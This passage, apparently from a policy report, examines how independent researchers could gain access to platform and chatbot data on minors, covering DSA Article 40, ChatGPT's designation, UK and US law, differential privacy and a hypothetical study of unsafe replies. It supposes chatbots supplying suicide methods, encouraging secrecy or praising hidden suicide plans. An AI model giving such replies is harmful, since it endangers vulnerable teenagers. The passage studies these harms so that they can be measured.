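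The leaks and lawsuits also give companies a reason to do less research. Meta got into trouble partly because it had asked teenagers about their experiences. A competitor that had done no such research would have had nothing to leak. Requiring every large company to do the same basic studies would remove the advantage of not doing them.

The tools that social media companies offer outside researchers are of little use for studying minors. TikTok limits its research interface to public accounts of users aged 18 and over. Instagram makes teenagers' accounts private by default, which keeps most of them out of a library of public posts. These limits protect young people from strangers with research access, and few parents would want them removed, but studies that rely on these tools mostly cover adults.

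### How Article 40 works

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to ask for data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Article 40 provides one route to non-public data and another to public data.

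| | Non-public data, Article 40(4) | Public data, Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers at a research organization | Also researchers at non-profits or with no affiliation |
| Who decides | A national regulator | The company, at first |
| Conditions for both | Independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding, secure handling, no more data than necessary | The same |
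| Example | Results of a company's own experiments | Public posts and comments |

To get non-public data, a researcher applies through an EU website to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator responsible for the act. She can apply in her own country, but the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base decides. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Its *Researcher survey report* (2025) counted 15 of the 25 designated services as the regulator's responsibility.

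If the coordinator approves, the researcher becomes a "vetted researcher" and the coordinator sends the company a formal request for the data. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. The two sides can try mediation, and Mondaq's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* notes that a company in Ireland may also be able to appeal the request.

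The coordinator also decides how the researcher accesses the data. For sensitive material, it can require a secure environment, where the researcher analyses the data on a controlled system and can't download it. The company can propose its own arrangements, but the European Commission's detailed rules don't bind the coordinator to accept them. Researchers had no such protection in the voluntary schemes, where the company designed the access and could end it.

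### The first applications

Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since late October 2025. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). An EU official acknowledged in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that no researcher had obtained any data by then. Coordinators still had not approved any applications in mid-September, according to a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

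One refusal shows why progress is slow. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team applied on the first day for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested some public posts missing from TikTok's research interface, reported content, and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. The team were experienced applicants, and two had taken part in a trial of the procedure. The Irish regulator rejected their application in February 2026 on five of seven criteria.

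One mundane reason was that the team could not prove its members worked at universities, because the documents were not in an official language of the regulator making the decision. The regulator also wanted more detail on independence, security, the choice of data and time period, and what the team would publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this and think universities should treat an application as a legal case, with lawyers and data protection staff involved from the start. They also accept that access to such sensitive data needs strict safeguards.

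Their account makes the record look less hopeless, since applicants can supply a missing translation. But if even people who helped to test the procedure failed to get through it, it will favour rich universities with large legal departments. Researchers who study several platforms also need a separate application for each one. By mid-September no company had yet received an order to hand over non-public data, so nobody knew how hard the companies would resist.

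Companies may also dispute what counts as data. The act never defines the word, and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) finds that platforms tend to interpret it as anonymous totals and ready-made datasets. Under that interpretation, researchers could count posts but not read them.

### Getting in, and finding half the posts

The rule on public data has produced more results, partly because the Commission has enforced it. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers proper access. The Commission objected to X's fees, its narrow view of who qualified and its ban on automated copying of public data. Companies vary widely in how they handle applications. Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of them, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

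In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan. X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers from copying public posts, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). National regulators, who advise the Commission through a joint board, had judged the plan insufficient. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an outside audit will follow, so it is too early to tell whether the fine worked.

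Meta's case is also unfinished. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. Meta's binding commitments of November 2026 cover how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The Commission's announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, does not mention researchers.

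Even approved researchers may get a distorted sample. Bekavac and Palmieri set up artificial accounts on Instagram and TikTok around the 2024 American and 2025 German elections and saved every post the apps recommended. They then requested the same posts through the companies' research tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of them. Within weeks, 18% to 23% of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, often because they broke TikTok's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political content.

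The tools also left out much of what the companies recorded about each post. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends to a user's browser. It omitted, among other things, warning labels and signs that TikTok had made a post less prominent. Researchers could therefore learn much less about TikTok's actions than about its users' behavior. Bekavac and Palmieri found the gaps only because they, like Giglietto, had a second source. A law that guarantees access but lets companies prevent independent data collection would make such gaps much harder to detect.

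### Why chats are harder than posts

Many social media posts are public, so outsiders can copy some and compare them with the data a company supplies. They can't do this with a teenager's private ChatGPT conversations unless she shares them. If a company accidentally left half its teenage users out of a dataset of chats, researchers might never notice. Access to public data, the part of Article 40 that has worked best so far, doesn't help with private chats.

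Privacy is also a much stronger reason to withhold a fifteen-year-old's account of her panic attacks than to withhold posts that X was already selling. Companies can still overuse the privacy argument, as Facebook did against the Ad Observatory.

Chat logs also differ from social media data in who produced the harmful words. Meta may be at fault for letting a stranger send a girl a cruel message on Instagram, but it didn't write the message, whereas a chatbot that tells her how to hide an eating disorder is the company's own product. A chat log is therefore usually more direct evidence against the company than a collection of posts, which gives the company more reason to withhold it. The company may also claim that the hidden instructions behind a reply are trade secrets. But a chatbot has no privacy to protect, so researchers can publish its replies more freely than another teenager's messages,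 as long as they remove anything that repeats what the girl confided.

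## Could independent researchers be given access to minors' chats?

Suppose researchers want to know how often ChatGPT gives a dangerous reply when a teenager writes that she wants to die. OpenAI holds the conversations they would need. The researchers could try to get access through OpenAI or a regulator, or collect copies from users. The table compares five designs.

| Design | What researchers see | Who could block or distort the work | Privacy risk | What it can answer |
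|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company partnership | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company, at every stage | Low if its staff do the analysis, higher if it hands over logs | Any question the company accepts, including experiments |
| Secure environment | Full or redacted chats that they can't download | Whoever selects the data and runs the system | Moderate, because people read the chats | How replies go wrong, including in unexpected ways |
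| Queries run inside the company | Totals only | The company, through wrong labels or missing records | Low, if the totals hide small groups | How common a harm is, once someone has defined it |
| Donation repository | Full chats from volunteers | Parents, minors who decline, and companies that make export difficult | High if the repository leaks, though donors agreed to share | How conversations develop over months, but not prevalence |
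| Regulator-ordered disclosure | Whatever the regulator specifies | The regulator, or a company that contests the order | Depends on the kind of access ordered | Questions a company would rather avoid |

These designs can overlap. For example, a regulator could order a company to open a secure environment or answer queries. The Center for Humane Technology describes today's partnerships as one-off, time-limited and hard to get without contacts inside the company. It also warns that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

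Researchers can write a query for the company to run on its logs and receive only the totals. OpenMined, which develops software for this kind of analysis, has proposed such systems to Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator. Queries work well when researchers know what they are looking for. For example, a query could count the teenagers who mentioned suicide and received no helpline number. But it wouldn't reveal that a chatbot had begun praising girls for keeping their suicide plans secret unless somebody had thought to check. Someone reading a few hundred chats in a secure environment might notice this.

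A donation repository would also let researchers read whole conversations and follow the same users for years. In the ChatGPT histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected from adults in four countries, conversations in which users mainly expressed themselves rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more. Individual users showed the same rise, so newcomers alone did not cause it. A British taskforce has proposed moving from one-off exports towards continuous donation, according to Boutopoulou, the lead author of its report. This would keep the data up to date, but researchers would need staff ready to respond to suicidal messages.

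### Two models from medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors the safety of medicines by querying health records through its Sentinel system. Insurers and health-care organizations convert their records to a common format and keep them on their own computers. To find out whether a drug is linked to strokes, for example, the FDA's team sends each organization the same program and combines the results. The Center for Humane Technology wants chatbot companies to build a shared query system, which would let researchers compare products.

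An important difference from Sentinel is that insurers report on drugs they did not make, whereas a chatbot company would be reporting on its own product. It could leave out records or use a detector that misses the worst cases, so an outside auditor would have to check both the records and the detector. Strokes are also easier to count because medical records contain a diagnosis code for them, while suicidal messages would have to be labeled by software, which would make some errors.

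UK Biobank is closer to a donation repository. Half a million people aged 40 to 69 joined between 2006 and 2010, gave blood and other samples, and let researchers follow their health records. Approved researchers anywhere in the world can study the data. This shows that people will share very private information for decades if they trust the organization that looks after it.

Only about 5.5% of those invited to join UK Biobank did so, and they were healthier than average. It is therefore much better for studying how smoking relates to disease than for estimating how many people smoke. A repository of chats would have the same limitation. It would also be harder to run for minors, who would need a parent's permission and should be asked again at 18. Chats, unlike blood samples, can also reveal what a friend said in confidence.

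### How noise protects a count

Even a total can reveal what one child told a chatbot. Suppose a company reports each week how many pupils at a school mentioned self-harm to its chatbot. If the number rises from 20 to 21 in a week when only one girl started using the chatbot and nobody else's chats changed, her classmates can guess that she mentioned self-harm.

Differential privacy, the technique behind the noise in OpenAI's Signals figures, prevents this. Its strength depends on a parameter called ε (epsilon), and smaller values give more protection. Adding or removing one person's records can make any possible result at most e^ε times as likely. At ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so including the girl's records can make any published number at most about 11% more likely.

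One way to meet this standard is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has a sharp peak. When each person can change the count by at most one, the standard deviation of the noise is:

standard deviation = √2 / ε = 1.414 / 0.1 ≈ 14

The noise is the same size for every count, so it obscures small ones most, as it did in Facebook's link data.

| True number of users | Where 95% of published counts would fall | Standard deviation of the noise as a share of the true number |
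|---|---|---|
| 20 | −10 to 50 | 71% |
| 2,000 | 1,970 to 2,030 | 0.7% |

A harm that affects 0.02% of teenagers would affect 2,000 out of ten million, so a very large company could publish a useful total. But if it broke that total down by country, age and week, many groups would include only about 20 affected teenagers. If a safety update then cut the number in one group from 20 to 10, the noise in the difference between the two published counts would have a standard deviation of 20, twice the actual reduction.

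Setting ε to 1 would reduce the noise to about 1.4 users, but one person's presence in the data could then make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. Repeated questions also weaken the protection because their ε values add up. Fifty questions at 0.1 each give a total of 5, which raises the guaranteed limit on that effect from 1.105 times to about 148 times. Someone therefore has to ration the questions, which gives that person some control over the research.

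Counting conversations instead of users requires adding more noise. If one teenager can contribute up to 50 conversations, hiding her contribution takes 50 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 707. A company could avoid this by counting at most one conversation per user, but the count would no longer show how often the harm recurs.

### Why transcripts need different protection

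Differential privacy works when a result would be almost the same without any one person's data. It doesn't suit a transcript of one girl's conversations, which depends entirely on her data. Enough noise to hide her contribution would have to replace most of what she wrote, including the details researchers need to judge the chatbot's replies.

A company could train a model under differential privacy and have it write artificial transcripts. These might reproduce common patterns, but the method limits how much the model learns from any one person, so unusual conversations would tend to disappear. For real transcripts, researchers have to rely on redaction, secure systems and penalties for misuse, which reduce the privacy risk but don't provide a mathematical guarantee.

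### Does Europe's access law cover ChatGPT?

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that this was the first such designation for an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Vetted researchers will then be able to request OpenAI's non-public data under Article 40, but it isn't clear whether they can request ordinary chats.

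The Commission based the designation on ChatGPT's web search, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use ChatGPT for conversation, which doesn't always involve a search. They also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service, a precedent OpenAI could use to argue for a narrow interpretation.

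There is a good argument for broader access. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may qualify. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules* that ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, and that OpenAI did not dispute the Commission's description of it as a "hybrid service". A teenager could describe a suicide plan in one message and get a web search in reply to the next, and it would make little sense to let researchers study only the second reply.

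If the broader interpretation prevails, researchers could request the kinds of data listed in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), including individual users' engagement histories, the results of product tests and records of changes to moderation systems. They could start with OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT for Teens, which are less private than transcripts. Under the regulation, commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions of access but not automatic refusal.

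Researchers will still have to wait for a decision, since regulators normally have 80 working days to decide on an application, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Researchers who apply in early January 2027 might not get an answer until late April or May, and OpenAI could then ask for changes.

Most other chatbots are harder for researchers to access. Chatbots built into designated services, such as Meta AI in Instagram, may be covered as part of those services, but a standalone companion app with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU is not.

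### A British power that nobody has used

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) lets ministers make rules requiring online services to provide information for independent research into online safety. The rules could include fines for companies that refuse. But ministers must first consult regulators, companies and researchers, and Parliament must approve the first set of rules. By 30 March 2026, the government had not published a consultation, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026).

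The taskforce that proposed continuous donation also wants an independent body to handle requests for data held by companies. It concluded that researchers still face significant barriers, including in studies of children's wellbeing (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Its proposals were about social media, so they would need changes to work for private chats.

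The power also covers only services regulated under the Online Safety Act. Woodhouse's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that these include search services and services where users share content with one another. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that a standalone chatbot falls outside the act if it neither searches the live internet nor lets users share its replies. In December 2026 the government began consulting on how to close this gap for illegal content, but researchers would still need the separate access rules.

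### What American authorities can demand

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and limit their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC issued them under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

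The answers go to the FTC, not to researchers, and the FTC is not allowed to publish companies' trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It can publish a report based on the answers, but this may take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. They must report how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs, so it may also cover some general-purpose chatbots.

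The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If one company reports 10,000 and another 5,000, the first may have more users in distress, or it may be better at noticing them. A company could lower its figure by missing more suicidal messages. The law doesn't require separate figures for minors. It also doesn't require companies to report how many users should have received a referral, and without that number nobody can calculate how often the chatbot failed to give one.

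New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has little relevance to minors' chats. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report safety incidents, but it focuses mainly on catastrophes such as mass deaths. U.S. senators have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would give researchers access to data from online platforms. Earlier versions defined a platform by the content its users share with one another, a definition that fits Instagram much better than a chatbot that people talk to privately.

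### Should anyone open the chats?

The Center for Humane Technology argues that without real transcripts, clinicians can't study how chatbots affect people over weeks and months, and outside experts can't check companies' safety claims. Psychologists may also miss kinds of harm that nobody has named yet.

A privacy advocate could reply that the need for better evidence doesn't entitle researchers to read everything, since they could check many of a company's claims with queries that don't reveal anyone's words. This is a good reason to use queries first, but researchers can't use them to find a harm that nobody has defined. To find one, someone has to read conversations, though a few hundred may be enough.

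The case against giving researchers any access to minors' chats begins with how much people tell a chatbot. Christakis writes in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, "A search query reveals a topic. A chatbot conversation reveals a life." A teenager who learns that researchers may read her chats could stop confiding in the chatbot, and she may have nobody else to tell. A leak could do lasting damage. She also didn't agree to take part in research when she asked the chatbot for help.

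One argument for access is that a well-designed study would expose a few hundred redacted passages to a few trained people, and might reveal a fault that affects many thousands of users. A weaker argument is that these conversations are not confidential now. Christakis examined the policies of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that all five companies can have people read users' chats. Google warns Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. But these practices don't justify a further intrusion, and researchers would be reading for a purpose that the teenager never expected.

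Christakis's own proposal shows how privacy and research can conflict. He wants companies to offer a "Sealed Mode" for conversations about health, with rapid deletion, no use for training and very limited human access. This would protect teenagers from careless companies but destroy much of the evidence about dangerous replies. Companies could still run approved counts before deletion, and the independent reviews he recommends could check whether the chatbot's safeguards worked.

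In the EU, a formal request under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act largely answers companies' objection that privacy law forbids them to share data. According to the Commission's regulation, the request legally obliges the company to provide the data, which gives it a basis under the GDPR for doing so, including for sensitive information such as health. Researchers still need their own legal basis.

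Companies also worry about cost and open-ended demands. Project DISCO's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, a post on a technology trade association's blog, objects that "online safety matters" is potentially a very broad category. That is a fair criticism of the British power, but ministers can limit the rules to particular services and kinds of research, and can let companies charge fees. Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services* also includes a milder option, clarifying the existing rules, which would help companies that want to share data but fear breaking the law.

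OpenAI has a stronger complaint about unequal treatment. If it has to open its records while companion apps do not, journalists will write about ChatGPT's failures because those are the only ones anyone can count. The duty should therefore extend to other chatbots that many minors use, even those with far fewer than 45 million users.

### A study of replies to suicidal teenagers

A regulator could combine queries with a secure environment to answer the question about dangerous replies. The study would cover ChatGPT for Teens accounts in the EU over three months. The numbers below are invented.

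1. **Fix the question.** The researchers ask what share of conversations in which a teenager expresses suicidal intent contain an unsafe reply. Before seeing any data, they publish a definition of "unsafe" written with clinicians and young people. It covers replies that supply a method, encourage secrecy or ignore the danger, and a refusal does not automatically count as safe.
2. **Get approval.** An ethics board reviews the plan, including the decision not to ask each family. The regulator then sends OpenAI a formal request.
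3. **Check that the records are complete.** Adult testers open teenage accounts beforehand and write an agreed set of messages. If some of their conversations are missing from the data, real ones may be missing too. OpenAI must not know which accounts are theirs.
4. **Find the conversations.** OpenAI's software searches the logs and flags 6,000 conversations. The researchers count only one conversation per teenager, so a few heavy users can't dominate the result.
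5. **Read a sample.** Software removes names from a random 600. Pairs of clinicians read them in the secure environment, and a third settles disagreements. If a teenager may still be in danger, they alert a named person at OpenAI, which can identify the account.
6. **Calculate the rate.** The clinicians decide that 400 of the 600 conversations really express suicidal intent, and that 60 of those contain an unsafe reply. That is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 19%.
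7. **Publish it.** Noise at ε = 0.1 would typically move the 60 by about 14, which would change the result by 3.5 percentage points. At ε = 1 the change would be about a third of a point, a better choice for one important figure. The researchers publish it with the definition, the number of conversations read and how often the clinicians agreed.

If two clinicians each spend ten minutes on every conversation, the reading takes about 200 hours, so cost is unlikely to prevent such a study.

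The weakest step is finding the conversations. OpenAI's software will miss some, particularly those where a teenager only hints at what she plans to do. ChatGPT is likely to miss many of the same hints and reply as if nothing were wrong, so the conversations the software misses may contain the worst replies.

Suppose 5,000 conversations express suicidal intent. The 6,000 flagged conversations include about 4,000 of them, and 15% of those 4,000 contain an unsafe reply. If 60% of the 1,000 missed conversations also contain one, the true rate is 24%, well above the published confidence interval.

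The researchers could run their own detector and read a sample of the conversations that only it flagged. The Commission's regulation would help, because it bars companies from restricting researchers' analytical tools unless the regulator's request allows it. But a second detector might miss the same hints.
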